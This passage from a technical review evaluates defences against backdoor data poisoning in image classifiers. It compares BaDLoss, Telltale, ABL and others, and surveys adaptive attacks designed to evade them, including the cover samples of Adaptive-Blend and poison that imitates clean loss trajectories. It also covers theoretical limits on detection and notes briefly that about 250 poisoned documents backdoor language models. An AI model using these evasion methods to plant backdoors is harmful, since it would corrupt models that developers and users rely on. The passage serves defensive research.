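However, this works only if false alarms are spread fairly evenly, and the GTSRB results suggest they may not be. With BaDLoss, someone who supplied 500 clean pictures of the rarest signs could expect about 263 rejections, compared with about 128 for the same number of clean pictures of the most common signs. The company would need to compare contributors who supply similar material, and then look for other evidence, such as a shared trigger. An attacker could also spread the 25 pictures over 25 accounts, which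 would add only one flag to each.

### How researchers test the defences

Most of the results for these defences come from the people who designed them. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad and colleagues examined how 183 papers from nine leading AI and security conferences tested their defences. They also ran a selection of the defences themselves, on three image datasets and with four kinds of network. (The paper gives the number of defences as 15 in some places and 16 in others.)

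They found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the full ImageNet. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that 73% used *only* the two small datasets, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers used three datasets.

Nearly all the image defences were tested mainly on CIFAR-10. Confusion Training, BaDLoss and Telltale also have results on ImageNet, although Telltale's come from a short fine-tuning run. CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to false alarms because its ten classes are all the same size. All three false positive rates on unpoisoned data come from CIFAR-10, so they may understate false alarms on web data, where some subjects are much rarer than others.

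The choice of network may matter too. Abad and colleagues found that researchers mostly used ResNets, and that many defences did worst on CIFAR-100 when the network was a vision transformer, a newer design. Almost all the image experiments described here used ResNets or other convolutional networks.

#### Attacks and settings

BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks in the survey, and Abad and colleagues say that none of the five most common was newer than 2021. They also say that researchers largely ignore clean-label attacks. This criticism applies less to the defences described here, since the original tests of ABL, ASD, Confusion Training, ASSET, BaDLoss and Telltale all included at least one such attack. Partial backdoors are a more serious gap, particularly for BaDLoss, whose designers didn't test it against any.

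Old baselines can also make a new defence look stronger than it is. ABL, from 2021, is the newest of the defences that researchers most often use for comparison. The Telltale paper sets a harder test by comparing its defence with Confusion Training and ASSET.

According to Abad and colleagues, most defences have settings that their designers found by experiment, with no clear way to choose them for an unknown attack. Examples include the share of data that BaDLoss removes and the size of the side branch in TR. In BaDLoss's favour, Alex and colleagues tuned both it and its competitors on CIFAR-10.

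#### A warning from ImageNet

Abad and colleagues reran only one of the main defences described here, ABL. They used the default settings in its official code, whereas Alex and colleagues had replaced its unlearning stage. On ImageNet, networks trained with ABL reached an average accuracy of 69.7% without poison, but 0.2% or less at every poisoning rate from 0.5% to 20%, which is about what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell more gradually, from 79.9% without poison to 53.1% at 5% poisoning and 17.9% at 20%.

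ABL ruined the network on ImageNet when 0.5% or 1% of the data was poisoned, yet the attack success rate was 0%, which on its own would suggest that the defence had worked perfectly. At 20% poisoning, the rate was 100%, presumably because the network gave every picture the target label.

The default settings may explain ABL's poor results on ImageNet, since Li and colleagues developed the method on much smaller datasets. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using defaults probably made several defences look worse than they could be. Better settings might improve ABL's results on ImageNet, but a defender would have to find them without knowing the attack.

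This kind of failure is easy to miss in published results. At AI conferences, about 65% of the papers reported the attack success rate and only about 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Gao and colleagues reported neither measure for networks trained on data that Telltale had cleaned.

#### What the papers leave out

Most papers in the survey don't discuss what a defence does when there is no attack. Li and colleagues tested ABL on clean data, and Gao and colleagues did the same for Telltale, but Alex and colleagues report no such test for BaDLoss. In their single-attack experiments, with at most about 3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BaDLoss lowered average accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, so it would probably lower accuracy by about seven points on a completely clean copy.

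Only about 5% of the papers report running time, but the share is higher among those on the defences described here. The papers on ASD, EPIC and BMC, among others, compare each defence's computing time with that of alternatives.

A more widespread weakness is that results often don't show how much they vary between training runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times for each defence and found that the attack success rate varied a lot for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy was mostly stable. The main results for BaDLoss and Telltale are single figures with no measure of this variation. Small numbers of poisoned pictures add to the uncertainty. If we treat the 25 Narcissus pictures as independent trials, catching 24 of them gives a 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate of about 80% to nearly 100%, before allowing for differences between training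 runs.

The survey covers only nine conferences, and its experiments are limited to images. Its list of papers includes BaDLoss and PIPD but omits Telltale, which appeared at one of those conferences. Abad and colleagues claim that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know about them, but by their own count about 58% of the papers consider such an attacker. That count doesn't separate serious attempts from token ones, and very few attacks have specifically targeted loss trajectories.

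## Attackers who know the defence

Narcissus and partial backdoors evade several of these defences, although nobody designed them to. An attacker who had read the papers could work out what a defence assumes about poison and make poison that violates the assumption. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. The attacker usually still controls only a small part of the data and cannot control how the defender trains the network.

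*SoK* found that about 55% of the AI conference papers it reviewed consider an adaptive attacker, compared with 67% of the security conference papers. It adds that testing against such an attacker isn't enough to show that a defence works. One reason for caution is that the people who propose a defence often also design the attack on it, as with ASD and TR, and they have little incentive to make that attack strong.

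### Adaptive-Blend: mixing poison with clean data inside the network

Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and similar defences look at how a trained network represents the pictures in each class. They depend on what Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call latent separability, which means that poisoned and clean pictures in the target class form two distinct groups. (Four of the five researchers also worked on Confusion Training.)

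Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why the groups form. The network may give the trigger a very strong signal, because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture, or it may learn a separate rule for the trigger that doesn't depend on the rest of the picture.

Their two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, counter both tendencies with cover samples, which make the network combine the trigger with the rest of the picture. The training pictures also carry weaker, more varied triggers than the one the attacker uses on the finished network.

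The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, in percent. SCAn and SPECTRE are two newer defences of the same kind. The "ordinary patches" are the Adaptive-Patch patches without the adaptive techniques.

| | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | Ordinary patches | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, no defence | 89.0 | 76.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Detection rate, Spectral Signatures | 53.8 | 13.3 | 62.7 | 10.0 |
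| Detection rate, Activation Clustering | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Detection rate, SCAn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Detection rate, SPECTRE | 96.4 | 6.9 | 94.7 | 0.0 |

The results for SPECTRE are the clearest evidence that adapting an attack helps it evade a defence. In a new network trained on data that SPECTRE had cleaned, Blend succeeded 5.7% of the time and Adaptive-Blend 69.0%. The results for Activation Clustering can't show whether adapting the attacks helped, because it missed the ordinary versions too.

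These attacks become easier to detect as the amount of poison grows, because the network then learns a strong signal for the trigger despite the cover samples. Detection also depends on the network, which the attacker doesn't choose. Spectral Signatures caught 3.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison with MobileNetV2 but 59.3% with VGG16. An attack designed to break one defence's assumption can also fail against a defence that relies on a different one. Neural Cleanse, which searches for the trigger, cut the success rate of Adaptive-Patch to 2.2%.

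Qi and colleagues also ran the first stage of ABL, which isolates the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. With either adaptive attack, none of the isolated pictures were poisoned. With ordinary Blend, only 0.4% were poisoned, which is no better than chance because Blend had poisoned 0.3% of the dataset. With BadNets the figure was 4.2%, or about 21 of 500 pictures. ABL isolated few poisoned pictures at such a low poisoning rate even with the ordinary attacks, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the rate than about the cover samples.

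### Adaptive-Blend against Telltale, Confusion Training and ASSET

In 2025, Gao and colleagues, who designed Telltale, ran Adaptive-Blend against three of the newer detectors. They poisoned 150 pictures in CIFAR-10 and added 150 cover samples. With no defence, the attack succeeded 73.80% of the time. The last two columns give the percentages as approximate numbers of pictures.

| Detector | Detection rate (%) | False positive rate (%) | Poisoned pictures missed | Clean pictures flagged |
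|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telltale | 95.33 | 1.97 | 7 | 980 |
| Confusion Training | 93.45 | 4.90 | 10 | 2,440 |
| ASSET | 65.34 | 24.61 | 52 | 12,270 |

ASSET did badly on both measures. The 52 pictures it missed might be enough to keep a backdoor working, since Qi and colleagues found that an attack with 50 ordinary Blend pictures succeeded 69.7% of the time. Cover samples left in the data would lower that success rate.

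Telltale did best, although its false positive rate was more than three times as high as in any of its main CIFAR-10 tests. The 150 cover samples count as clean, but they can't explain the increase, because Telltale flagged at least about 830 other clean pictures.

Gao and colleagues conclude that Telltale can neutralise sophisticated adaptive attacks, but their experiment doesn't justify such a broad claim. Telltale withstood Adaptive-Blend, which targets the assumption behind other defences that poisoned and clean pictures form separate groups in the network's internal representations. Telltale instead examines how the loss changes late in training. Representations affect the loss, because the network's last layer turns them into the probabilities that determine it. But Adaptive-Blend only tries to make the two groups overlap, and doesn't try to give a poisoned picture the same sequence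 of losses as a clean one. Gao and colleagues report no attack that tries to match the losses.

*SoK* makes a similar point about stealth in general. Adaptive-Blend is hard to detect in a network's representations but not in the pictures themselves, while the reverse is true of WaNet. *SoK* recommends testing each defence against attacks hidden in different places, and lists pixels, representations, weights and frequencies, but not the course of training. Only 9 of the 183 papers measured stealth.

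### Poison that the network learns at a normal speed

BaDLoss flags a picture if its loss trajectory is far from those of known clean pictures. An attacker could evade it with poison that the network learns about as quickly as it learns clean data.

There is good reason to think such poison exists. One version of Blend is harder to learn than clean data at low poisoning rates and easier at high ones, so the average speeds should be about the same at some rate in between. Alex and colleagues, who designed BaDLoss, concede that it may struggle against an attacker who chooses the rate this way. They also say it succeeded partly because no existing attack had tried to imitate clean trajectories, though the stripes attack may have come close by accident.

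However, matching the average is not enough, because BaDLoss scores each picture separately. In the earlier worked example, the fast-learned poison had losses of 1.0, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the slow-learned poison had losses of 2.5, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.2. If half the poisoned pictures followed each pattern, their average losses would be 1.75, 1.25, 1.0 and 0.6. The average is only 0.68 from reference picture A, but the individual pictures are 1.47 and 2.30 away, so BaDLoss could still catch both halves.

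BaDLoss compares each picture only with the most similar references, which also helps the attacker, because a poisoned picture only needs to resemble some of the clean ones, perhaps the moderately difficult ones. The attack can still work if imitation fails for most of the poisoned pictures, since a few dozen that escape detection may be enough.

### Would imitation take too many training runs?

Alex and colleagues reply that deliberately imitating clean losses would be very expensive. In the most thorough version, the attacker would adjust the trigger, train a network to check the losses, and repeat this many times. They argue that the expense makes the attack pointless for any commercial purpose. They also mention imitating clean losses on a proxy model, a substitute network that the attacker trains, but expect this to be impractical too. They tested neither approach and leave simpler ones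 to future work.

The argument about cost isn't convincing for datasets of the size used in most of the BaDLoss experiments. An attacker could afford to repeat BaDLoss's short detection phase on CIFAR-10 many times, stopping after finding one version of the attack that works. Cost would be a more serious obstacle on a dataset the size of ImageNet, though a smaller proxy might reduce it. An attacker also doesn't need a commercial motive.

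A better objection is that poison which looks normal on the attacker's network may not look normal on the defender's. In BaDLoss's threat model, the attacker doesn't know the defender's network or training settings. The experiments with different learning rates and cropped images suggest that small differences in either can change how quickly a network learns a trigger.

Gao and colleagues (the group behind ASD, not Telltale) provide the most relevant evidence. They used a single clean network to design a trigger meant to be learned slowly. The strongest version defeated ABL, but the attack failed against ASD, even though they assumed the attacker could see the whole dataset and knew the design of the defender's network.

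ASD's constantly changing training data may explain the difference. BaDLoss and Telltale record losses during ordinary training, which an attacker can reproduce much more closely. This suggests that a proxy would work better against them than against ASD. But BaDLoss also flags pictures that the network learns unusually slowly, so the attacker would have to make the network learn the poisoned pictures at close to normal speed, not just more slowly.

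TR, the defence with a removable side branch, depends on the network representing poisoned and clean pictures differently, so Zhu and colleagues designed an attack that makes the representations similar. It succeeded 80.84% of the time with no defence but almost never against TR. Zhu and colleagues explain that the similarity relied on a special term in the attacker's training loss and was hard to transfer to a network trained without that term. The attack also reduced clean accuracy, which was only 75.58% without TR and 90.03% with it, so a developer would probably have noticed that something was wrong. Another of their attacks, designed to make the network learn poisoned pictures more slowly, did no better against TR.

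None of this shows whether a proxy that takes little compute would defeat BaDLoss or Telltale. Researchers could test this fairly simply by making the attacker's network differ from the defender's by a known amount and measuring how quickly the imitation fails.

### Does a less visible backdoor work less well?

Making poison look normal may also weaken the backdoor. Li and colleagues made a similar argument for ABL, claiming that strong attacks are easy to learn. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) gives the idea some support. It identifies three main influences on a backdoor's success: the share of poisoned examples, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model. The attacker controls the first two, and reducing either to hide the poison should make the backdoor weaker.

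The defender can choose a simpler model, but may not want to. A network that can memorise random labels for a whole dataset has plenty of capacity to learn an extra rule about a trigger. It can do so without losing any accuracy on clean pictures, so high clean accuracy does not prevent a backdoor.

As Qi and colleagues added cover samples to the Adaptive-Blend attack, its success rate with no defence fell from 89.0% to 56.5%, but SPECTRE's detection rate also fell, from 67.3% to zero. Cover samples therefore helped the attacker when the defence was used. After cleaning and retraining, the attack succeeded 9.1% of the time without cover samples and 62.8% of the time with the most cover samples. A backdoor that works more than half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can try again.

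The attacker can also recover much of the lost effectiveness by using a stronger trigger on the finished network than in the training data. Adaptive-Blend, which does this, succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 52.1% when Qi and colleagues used the same trigger in both places. The full version was also harder to detect. This weakens the argument for ABL, which relies on the trigger in the training data being easy to learn, because the attacker can train the network with a weaker trigger than the one used in the attack.

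Other attacks were almost as effective despite being designed to evade the defence. Adaptive-Patch lost about one percentage point on CIFAR-10, although on GTSRB it succeeded only 63.1% of the time. The slow-learning trigger designed against ASD succeeded 99.8% of the time on an undefended network, with a clean accuracy of 94.8%. So a network can learn a trigger slowly and still learn it very well by the end of training.

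How much an attacker gives up to avoid detection may also vary between poisoned examples within one attack. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes a defence that uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and measures how uncertain a network's predictions are. In tests with fainter and partly hidden triggers, many poisoned pictures escaped detection, but these mostly carried weak triggers, and the defence caught most of the pictures with strong ones. The missed pictures may still do harm, because Adaptive-Blend shows that weakly marked training pictures can support a strong attack later. The defence doesn't use loss trajectories, so the result is only indirect evidence about BaDLoss or Telltale.

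### Attackers can study training dynamics too

Attackers can take the same measurements as defenders. Anyone with a similar dataset can train a network on it and record which examples it learns late or keeps forgetting. An attacker can then use this record to choose which examples to poison, instead of picking them at random.

*RAMP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in malware detectors, cites earlier work showing that attacks work better when the attacker poisons examples that are harder to learn. It also cites a study in which attackers got better results by poisoning harmless programs that resembled malware. *RAMP* builds on this idea for clean-label attacks, which are usually harder to carry out because the attacker can't change the labels.

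A likely explanation is that a network relies more on the trigger when the rest of the example is less useful for predicting the label. If a picture of a truck is easy to recognise, the network can learn the label "truck" without using the yellow square, but when the truck is half hidden, the square is more useful than the visible part of the truck.

This kind of selection could also make detection harder. The network would have learned these pictures slowly even without a trigger, so a slow trajectory would look like ordinary difficulty. If the trigger speeds up learning, the two effects might partly cancel and leave a trajectory close to the average. But BaDLoss tends to discard difficult pictures, so it might remove this poison by accident. The experiments with loss-based defences don't settle this, because none of them varied how the attacker chose which pictures to poison.

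### What no detector can do

Some attacks cannot be detected, even in principle, from the dataset alone. Suppose that in one world, 1% of pictures show trucks with a yellow square, the logo of a haulage firm. In another world, the firm doesn't exist and those trucks are plain. If an attacker in the second world pastes yellow squares onto the plain trucks, the result is exactly the kind of dataset that an honest collector would have in the first. A network's loss trajectories would look the same on both datasets, so any detector that flags the attacker's dataset must also flag the honest collector's.

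Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, prove a general version of this. (This is a different Wang from the one who designed BMC.) Let $U$ and $V$ be two possible distributions of clean data, and $\delta(U,V)$ the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. An attacker can turn a dataset of $N$ examples from $U$ into one that is distributed exactly like a dataset from $V$, by altering on average

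$$\delta(U,V)\cdot N$$

examples. In the case of the trucks, $\delta$ is 0.01, so the attacker needs about 500 changes in a dataset of 50,000.

The defender can escape this only by ruling out one of the two worlds. They might know that no such firm exists, have a clean reference set in which no truck has a yellow square, or assume that backdoors have some recognisable property. According to Alex and colleagues, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) assume that backdoor images contain the strongest features in the dataset, which would make them easy to learn. Alex and colleagues reject this as a general rule because the network learned some of their attacks more slowly than clean data.

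This limit matters most for clean-label poison that could plausibly occur in honest data. By contrast, a picture of a dog with a yellow square and the label "truck" is clearly mislabelled, and a defender who knows what "truck" means can in principle detect it.

Wang and colleagues also propose a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand, whether or not it tries to detect the poison. Suppose that even the most efficient learning method needs at least $n$ clean examples to classify a certain input correctly. They conjecture that with a training set of $N$ examples, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If $n$ were 500 and $N$ were 50,000, the limit would be around 100. Their reasoning is that at that limit, any sample of $n$ examples would contain about one poisoned example, so the learner could not count on seeing enough clean data.

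The limit applies to each input separately. A handwritten 1 is easy to learn and should withstand more poison than an 8 or a 9, which look more like other digits. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture only for some simplified problems. In one of them, every input has an unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise. With $m$ possible inputs, it needs about $m$ clean examples, and an attacker who alters about $1/m$ of the dataset can defeat any defence. The conjecture also lets the attacker remove clean examples and know the distribution they come from, which few real attackers could do.

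If the conjecture is right, an existing method called Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the limit, given a sufficiently efficient learner. It splits the training set into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models classify a picture as a dog and 30 as a truck. One poisoned example can affect only the model that trained on it, so an attacker with fewer than 20 poisoned examples can't change the result. This guarantee holds however well the attacker knows the defence, because it doesn't depend on the poison looking unusual. The drawback is that each model trains on only a small part of the data. Wang and colleagues changed the data augmentation so that each model learned more from its share, which doubled the number of poisoned examples the method could provably withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB.

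The conjectured limit grows with the dataset if $n$ stays the same. But in the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size they tested. Ordinary training on a very large dataset may therefore withstand far fewer poisoned examples than the best possible defence could.
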